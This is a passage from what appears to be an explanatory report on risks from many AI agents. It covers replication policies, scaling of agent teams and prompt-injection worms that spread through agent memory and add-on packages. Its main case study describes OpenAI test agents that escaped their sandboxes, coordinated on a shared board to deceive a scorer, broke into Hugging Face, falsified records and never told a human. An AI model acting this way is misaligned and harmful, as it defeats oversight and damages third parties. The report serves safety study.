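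The agents tested so far seem unlikely to multiply without limit unless people help them, mostly because there are too few suitable targets. Misuse is a nearer concern because a person can restart a chain that has died out, supply the first machines and choose the targets, so the population doesn't have to sustain itself. Air and colleagues think even people with modest resources may soon be able to launch replicating agents.

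### Replication in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both now give replication less weight in deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, one of its stricter levels of protection. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

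OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, once classed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Version 2 moved replication from the capabilities OpenAI tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

Air and colleagues record these changes without giving the companies' reasons. One possible argument for them is that a closed model can't replicate until someone or something steals its weights, so a company might do better to focus on hacking ability and the security of the weights. But the Claude models improved most at installing a copy, and a test of hacking alone would have given Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 nearly the same score. Neither policy covers Qwen's published weights, which the agents copied in every successful Palisade run.

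## Experiments with many agents: spread, gains and losses

Anyone with enough money can rent a thousand instances of a model, so running many agents doesn't require self-replication. What the extra instances achieve depends on the task, whether they can communicate, and whether anyone can tell which succeeded.

### Many attempts without contact

Under the repeated-attempt formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 99% chance of at least one success in five hundred attempts. The formula applies only if the attempts are independent.

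The formula is also less accurate when some systems are harder to break into than others. Suppose half of an attacker's targets have a weakness that an agent finds on 2% of attempts, and the other half have none. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but a hundred attempts on each system break into only 43% of them, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated attempts take models that are now old. Some of their results are set here against what the formula would give if every problem were equally hard:

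| Model and problems | Solved in one attempt | Attempts per problem | Solved if all were equally hard | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 250 | about 100% | 56% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | about 100% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | about 86% | 7.1% |

The gains are large, although some of Pythia's successes may be lucky guesses at short answers. They are still far below what the formula gives. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the gap. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. The success rate across a whole set of problems rises more slowly because the set contains some that the model almost never solves.

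*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the shape of the slower curve. If very hard problems are common enough, the share still unsolved after a large number of attempts, *n*, shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α), where α depends on how common those problems are. With α = 0.5, for example, each halving of the unsolved share requires four times as many attempts.

Running a weaker model several times can also make up for its lower ability. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the software faults for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. If the best models refuse to help someone, that person might therefore get similar results by running a cheaper, more compliant model many times.

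### Knowing which attempt worked

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics questions up to 10,000 times each. The right answer appeared at least once for 82.9% of questions after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. But when they chose one final answer by majority vote or with a grading model, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Tasks involving software faults or formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can test each attempt.

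When successes are rare, even a fairly good checker can pass more failures than real successes. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the checker wrongly passes 1% of failures, 10,000 attempts produce about ten real successes and a hundred false ones.

In many crimes, it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. A stolen password, for example, either opens the account or doesn't. An attacker looking for flaws in a program can often install a private copy and test every idea there, where failures use only computing power and nobody sees them. On a live login page, however, the site may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. If the only way to test a plan is to carry it out, running a thousand instances gives the planner more plans to choose from but doesn't help test them in advance.

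### Small teams and large ones

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated agents with teams on 12 long, automatically scored tasks, from speeding up code to exploiting an old browser flaw. Each agent had 12 hours, and most ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. On each task, the researchers ran about 100 agents alone and ten teams of ten, whose members could read and post on a shared forum.

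The isolated agents soon reached diminishing returns. The best of 20 had already achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 brought. A simple model explains why. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

expected best score of *N* agents = μ + *a*σ

Here *a* is about 1.5 for ten agents, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in agents adds less to *a* than the one before.

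Working in a team raised the average score. On the browser task, a single agent averaged 3.75 on a 16-point scale and a team of ten averaged 5.40. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams also beat the best of 100 isolated agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12. On a formal mathematics task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best isolated agent scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

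On the four tasks where the researchers tried larger teams, scores fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents tended to copy the best solution so far, which helps a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single idea too early. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. However, the researchers ran each of the larger sizes only one to five times. At the two largest sizes, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

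In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked for days to improve a model's training and shared their results. One agent's fix spread to the other three within six hours of its first use. From the 21st hour, every new best model was either a merger of several agents' models or developed from one. An automatic test scored each version, so the agents could tell which of their teammates' results were worth building on.

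### When teams do worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams of agents still help when they get no more computing power than one agent. They ran nine models on six sets of tasks, alone and in teams of up to four. In some teams an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, in others the agents talked among themselves, and others combined the two. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs.

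| Tasks | Score of one agent | Change with the best type of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and team types was −0.3%.

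Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the game, one agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. A team instead assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is a rough guide at best, since the best type of team still did better than a single agent on office tasks. Their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to.

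The equal budget also makes these results a poor guide to misuse, because a fraudster with more money can add agents without giving each one less time. *Local Work, Global Progress* and *AutoSwarm*, both from October 2026, report gains from teams, though from small samples. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, a team reached its target in all 20 runs of an optimisation task, compared with 16 for a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. In *AutoSwarm*, teams completed 10 to 15 percentage points more long command-line tasks than the baseline agents, averaged over two runs with each of three models. With one of those models, the team finished more tasks but also changed protected files more often, so a more productive team may do more unwanted damage.

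### How errors grow or get caught

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with an orchestrator held this to 4.4. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict a team's performance once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as efficiency.

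An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but it can also delay the other agents. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than both forum teams and isolated agents on the three tasks reported. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn of each other's findings only through the orchestrator.

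Agents that communicate can also talk each other into mistakes. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), agents followed their peers into error at rates of about 60% to 80% on three tasks. Groups of five did no better overall than groups of three, although members of the larger groups corrected their own wrong answers slightly more often.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) sets out a formula, from work by De Marzo, Castellano and García, for when a whole group of agents will agree. An agent that reads its peers' opinions adopts the majority view with probability:

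*P* = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the majority's lead and β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of agents hold one view and 40% the other, *m* is 0.2. *P* is then 69% with β = 2, so the majority grows, and 55% with β = 0.5, so it shrinks. Agreement across the group requires β above 1. For Llama-3-70B, β fell below 1 in groups larger than about 50. For more capable models, it was still above 1 at around 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models may therefore be able to reach agreement in larger groups, including on something false.

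Agents with access to everything their teammates write also cost more to run. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, so a hundred agents would use a hundred times as many tokens as ten. Performance rose and then fell as the groups grew. For one Llama model, accuracy on logic problems was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one.

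Adding agents improves a vote only if they contribute new information. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, for example, averaging a thousand answers reduces random error no more than averaging about ten independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial whether extra agents will add independent evidence or whether the benefit has reached a hard limit.

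### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest reported team of agents is OpenAI's, which worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

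People steered the work. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems to this one when it looked promising, and used a coding agent to pass the best ideas between groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through. This is a developer's account of its own success, and it includes no run of a single agent or a smaller team for comparison.

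OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, according to the technology publication Understanding AI. He gave most of the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". OpenAI's results partly support him, since nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours.

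Few wrongdoers could afford such a run. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, though the internal model's real cost is unknown.

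The main benefit of a large team may be speed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, as Understanding AI describes them, the biggest gain came between one agent and ten. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that if *n* agents do the work of *n*^λ, λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol. By that estimate, 10,000 agents do the work of only 100 to about 630. The extra speed could still greatly increase the harm if an attacker has to finish before someone repairs a flaw.

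Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that only a team could complete, even though single agents had plenty of time. It is still uncertain whether teams gain new abilities or only finish sooner.

### Training models to work together

The theoretical argument about accomplices assumed that copies with the same goal would co-operate easily. Noam Brown's account suggests that they also need to be skilled at co-operating. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve goals together. Brown called co-operation "a very difficult thing to train".

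Copying a model therefore isn't enough to produce a good team, and developers have some control over how well their models co-operate. But once a developer has trained a model to co-operate well, every copy has that skill, including copies run by people who misuse them. Agents can also use the skill to pursue a goal that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did when they organised themselves into teams during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

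### Instructions that spread between agents

Agents can pass on harmful instructions as well as useful findings. An attacker can hide text in something an agent will read, with instructions to carry out a task and pass the same text on.

An early demonstration was Morris II, which Cohen and others published in 2024. It used a self-copying prompt in emails handled by AI assistants. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Morris II's setting as a simplified one in which the poisoned text had no effect once the assistant stopped retrieving it.

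Another 2024 study, known as Agent Smith, simulated up to a million agents. Infection can spread very quickly through a network that large if agents are in frequent contact. If each infected agent infects one new agent per round, the number infected doubles every round and grows from one to about a million in 20 rounds. It is much less certain that real agents would be in contact that often and obey what they receive.

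Zhang and colleagues tested the second of these on OpenClaw, the platform whose agents have persistent memory. They ran the unmodified software on an isolated private network. An attack counted as a success only if the victim saved the instructions to the file it loads at the start of every session, carried them out after a restart, and then passed them on during an ordinary conversation. The infecting agent had up to three attempts.

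The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Results depended on the model and on how the instructions arrived:

| Model running the agent | Success on the first attempt | Success after up to three | Three attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

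The last column shows the rates calculated by applying the repeated-attempt formula to the first-attempt rates. In every case, retrying helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. An agent that had resisted once was more likely than average to resist again.

Add-on packages were the most successful route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Agents seem to have treated the set-up instructions in a package as more reliable than a request from a stranger. Kimi-K2.5 agents often saved the harmful instructions but then refused to carry them out. Some of the agents that refused still passed the instructions on.

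Memory made the infection last. In all 90 separate trials, the instructions were still in the agent's start-up file after five restarts.

The researchers also followed chains of up to five infections, which averaged 4.8 steps through packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Packages and pages carry exact text. Direct messages spread the infection less far because each agent rewrites the message before passing it on, and the wording gets weaker. For example, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague.

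### From test networks to deployed agents

Zhang and colleagues projected how an infection might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number in use. They assumed that every agent ran the same model and met five others in each round. With MiniMax-M2.5, each infected agent would at first infect 4.2 others per round (5 × 0.84), and the infection would approach its peak in seven or eight rounds. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% of agents would eventually be infected if owners cleaned 5% of the infected ones each round. If owners cleaned half, 37% would still be infected at any one time.

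The researchers conclude that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak. This depends heavily on the five contacts. In their model, an infection dies out if:

*k* × *s* < γ/(1 − γ)

Here *k* is the number of contacts per round, *s* is the success rate and γ is the share of infected agents that owners clean each round. If owners clean half of them, the right-hand side is 1. With only two contacts per round, Kimi-K2.5 agents would have *ks* = 2 × 0.40 = 0.8, so the infection would die out. Agents that work privately for one person may have few such contacts, while those in busy group chats could have many more than five.

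Permissions matter at least as much. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely in the researchers' tests, but none of the public configurations they examined had the critical protections switched on. By the same formula, sandboxing just over three quarters of agents would end the outbreak if all the agents ran MiniMax-M2.5 and owners cleaned half the infected ones each round. If owners cleaned only 5%, about 99% of agents would need one.

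Differences between agents offer less protection than they seem to. The attack worked to some degree on all five models, and an adapted version infected another platform, Hermes Agent, at comparable rates. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how to find similar weak points in different platforms automatically by analysing their source code. A mix of platforms would still slow an attacker who had to adapt the text for each one, and agents that can't edit their own start-up files would be less able to spread the attack.

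Agents can cause trouble for each other without passing on harmful instructions. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional internet outage in 2028 that sends companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Other agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, and power companies' agents respond to the extra demand for electricity with blackouts. This requires neither identical weights nor a spreading prompt, since every agent is doing its job and many are of different kinds. The essay suggests that developers could test how their models interact with other companies' models and publish the results.

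## An observed case: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records.

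### The test and its warning signs

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But all the sandboxes installed software from one shared server, and an agent could leave notes there that other agents could read.

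Agents had used the server this way before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it, and more agents soon found such notes and added their own. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and to an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

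On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and switched to an empty replacement, which erased the old messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

### From one message to 700 attackers

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing in the program used the output of the flaw the agent had to exploit. It left a message on the new server asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

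Within hours, agents on this board worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But under the instructions, they would fail if they didn't use the specified flaw. The agents inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their records to check whether they had used it, so they set out to deceive the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flags.

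The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about the scorer:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The first agent sets up the main board |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | It finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the board for a login |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | A second agent finds working logins exposed on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The second agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private data |
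| 11 July, about 16:00 | A third agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main organisers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

About 1,200 agents used the board during these days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents stopped early on 12 July for unknown reasons, though Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs.

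Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about a later ExploitGym run.

### The damage

OpenAI says its agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories, passwords and keys for live systems, and a limited amount of internal data. They also took files from private datasets, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

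Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with its public models or datasets, and says its published software was clean. The company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

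The agents also used an account at a second company to store stolen material, took over one customer's sandbox at the cloud provider Modal, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

The attack was a serious theft of private information, but the agents seem to have destroyed very little. Hugging Face's log of it contains more than 17,000 events, only about 24 for each of the 700 agents, so many of them probably did little on the company's servers.

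### Duplicates of one model

About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

This looks like a correlated failure, but identical weights can't fully explain it. OpenAI started "tens of thousands" of agents, which means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% of them ever used the board. Those that did were mostly stuck on similar tasks and read the same messages, and each new arrival could see that others had joined. One agent noted in its reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

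A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 running on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board took part in the attack, compared with about 60% of the research model's agents. This comparison is rough, because the 5% is approximate and the two groups may have had different tasks and budgets. It suggests that a mixture of models would have produced fewer attackers, though some GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined despite having different weights from most of the attackers.

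Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason (an agent could have several) | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| To take up an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

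The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most of the agents didn't need an order to join because they already had a reason to. OpenAI had given each agent its goal along with its task, so the agents didn't have to arrive at a common aim by themselves. Arriving at one is the hardest step in most accounts of how misaligned copies might collude.

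The agents' shared background also seems to have helped them communicate. The first message on the board was little more than a note that a certain flaw had "no consumer", yet other agents quickly responded. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. They suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may share enough context to fill the gaps. Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. The founder of the main board didn't know that an earlier one existed elsewhere on the server, and two agents independently invented personal mailboxes five hours apart.

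Some agents sought out duplicates, agents with exactly the same task, and formed teams with them to work on a solution or a way to cheat. A duplicate is a useful partner because everything it has learned about the task applies directly, but it is also likely to miss the same things.

None of the agents told a human. Searches of about 1,300 agents' records found three to six that considered doing so and none that tried. A conspiracy of 700 people would very probably have included an informer, so the agents' silence is some of the best evidence so far that copies make unusually reliable accomplices. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some agents noted that they had no obvious way to reach anyone, and reporting wasn't part of any agent's task.

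### Findings that outlasted the agents

The board worked as external memory that every agent could use. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent introduced itself there. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent's reasoning shows that it skipped inspecting some source code because the founder had already done so. It was the board's main organiser for the next two days.

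The handover saved work but also passed on a mistake. The founder's messages described the scorer as strict about how an agent got its flag, and its successor then organised hundreds of agents to get around a check that didn't exist. A single agent with the same false belief would have wasted only its own budget. (It's hard to say how much the messages contributed, since agents could have drawn the same conclusion from the ExploitGym paper.)

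The board stored files imperfectly. Agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, and Wijk and colleagues could decode only 4,489 (77%) of the 5,855 files they identified. But messages on the board survived when an agent's sandbox reset to an earlier state. These resets happened sometimes and erased the agent's recent history. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but had no record of sending.

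Some information also passed to agents that weren't part of the original attack. The first agents' runs had ended, but material they had left behind was still on the shared server. On 19 July, during a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found it and used it to regain administrator control.

When OpenAI erased the old message board on 6 July, the agents lost their messages, but they set up a new board within about two days. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using such boards, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of using a message board during the test. Erasing the board would not have removed this tendency, because it would have been in the model's weights, which every new instance shared.

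### Division of labour

Agents could use the board to divide up the work. The founder's successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

The agents worked on several projects at once. Some built easier versions of the programs they were meant to attack, others studied the scorer, and others maintained shared tools. During the attack on Hugging Face, different agents took over the organising and assigned the rest to separate "lanes".

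A single agent could not have done some of this work. The agents were trying to find out what the scorer did with a submission, but an agent stops running once it submits. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would send a message to the board when the scoring began. This could spoil the submission, and the agent that tried it would never see the result. The organiser had other agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left. At least half a dozen agents helped prepare a program that eventually sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

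Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". Other agents persuaded an agent with a very large remaining budget to agree to one, though the investigators couldn't determine how it went. The investigators noticed no free-riding, in which agents leave the shared work to others. That supports Sotala's argument that copies would avoid the usual problems of large groups, but OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, which could also explain the result.

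Many volunteers also had little to lose, because their tasks were impossible or they believed the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen the calculated flag. The agent that first suggested the reporting program deleted its own copy minutes before submitting, because it reasoned that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit to the others.

### Where coordination broke down

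The agents developed rules for shared equipment. "HOLD" meant that nobody else should change something, and "VETO" blocked a proposed action. The rules sometimes worked well. When the agent in charge of a file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a backup. The first agent later thanked it.

At other times agents ignored the rules or followed them only in form. One agent complained that many others were violating a hold. Another asked for vetoes on a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for replies, and went ahead when none arrived. A third found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to wait. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one trusted a signed message without checking the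 signature.

Bad theories also spread on the board. Agents trying to find out why sandboxes reset first blamed a lack of memory, until others reported resets when there was enough memory. One agent then predicted the next wave of resets from the timing of earlier waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at that time. In another case, an agent urged a second one to try forcing a reset. The second agent tried it and never reported back, and the others concluded that it had shut itself down for good.

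The agents wasted a lot of effort. The main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way past the imagined scorer, even after breaking into Hugging Face. The organiser had hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection.

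Most agents that expressed ethical doubts carried on, but a few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds, but continued with other parts of the attack. A third wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board first. One agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent complied.

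One agent's refusal made almost no difference to the attack, because there were 700 agents and any of the others could do its share. If the attack had relied on a single agent, a refusal would have ended it.

### How the test contributed

The people who made ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. They hadn't intended this, since it can be very hard to tell in advance. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

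(93% / 198) ÷ (7% / 700) ≈ 47

An agent with a solvable task might find the answer in an hour and stop, but one with an impossible task kept looking until it had tried everything it could reach, including the shared server. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to use the board when they could work longer, and it had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can get.

The number of agents mattered even before they were in contact, because only one had to start a board that others could find. As a hypothetical example, if each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, a run of 100 agents would produce a board about 1% of the time, and a run of 30,000 about 95% of the time. The subject of the test also raised the risk, since agents trying to hack a program have good reason to look for other versions of it online.

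In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and harness that customers get in its coding product. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If this result holds up, the usual instructions would have prevented most of the misbehaviour. But with 30,000 agents, even a rate 100 times lower could leave a few that try to break in, and a few were enough to start this board.

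### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

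The roughly 285 records they had during their second visit contained only about 30% of the attack's messages, by OpenAI's estimate. The final set of about 1,300 records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records, apparently as tests.

Most of these records are many millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. Such exaggeration would make the attack look like stronger evidence for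 amplification than it is.

The biggest gap is that Wijk and colleagues describe no comparison run with fewer agents or a more varied set of models. They believe that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the board's milestones, but they say the difficulty of those milestones is hard to judge without further experiments. They also find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A rerun would be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and locked away its weights.

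The argument that a group mattered is close to a matter of logic for the experiments in which an agent gave up its own run, but it is much weaker for the break-in. Three agents made the discoveries that led into Hugging Face's servers, each building on the last, and one of them made two of the four advances in the timeline. Hundreds of others joined after the first private data had been taken. A single agent with enough time might have taken the same steps in order. The group probably made the attack faster and broader, since many agents could look for logins or explore different machines at once, but nobody has measured by how much.

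### Competing explanations

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt treat the message board as central to the attack. They argue that it made the agents more dangerous as a group, because they could share discoveries and sacrifice some members' chances for the benefit of the rest. The agents knew they were acting outside their task, which counts against a claim in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee's statement in the same article that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" fits the evidence better. The agents wanted to pass a test and were willing to break in to do it. This was misalignment, but there is no sign that they wanted to do harm.

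OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that needed several unlikely things at once: impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its task. All three contributed, but the combination was less rare than this suggests, at least inside OpenAI. Agents there had been setting up message boards since May and had attacked the same server in June. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models generally tended to create such boards, and other companies' agents have reportedly done so too.

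OpenAI also expects criminals to copy the method and carry out more sophisticated attacks with groups of agents. Criminals could start an attack by naming the target, without setting impossible tasks, but they would need a capable model that complies and the money to run many instances of it for days. OpenAI had both, as well as a model trained to collaborate, so the attack is better evidence of what a leading developer's agents can do than of what an ordinary criminal could afford.

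A third explanation mostly blames poor containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The board required only basic permission to install software, not sophisticated hacking. If each agent had used a separate server, they would have had no easy way to find each other.

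This is a persuasive account of how OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and it is compatible with the view that contact between agents made the harm worse. Separate servers would have removed most of that contact, but thousands of agents would still have had the same weights, the same impossible tasks and several days to work on them. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, two agents independently took control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes, and one of them then reached the internet.

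## Observed cases: people who run many agents against many targets

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without a human order, but in most reported intrusions that use agents, a person picks the targets and hopes to gain from them. The important question in these cases is whether agents let one person or a small team do harm that used to require a large team.

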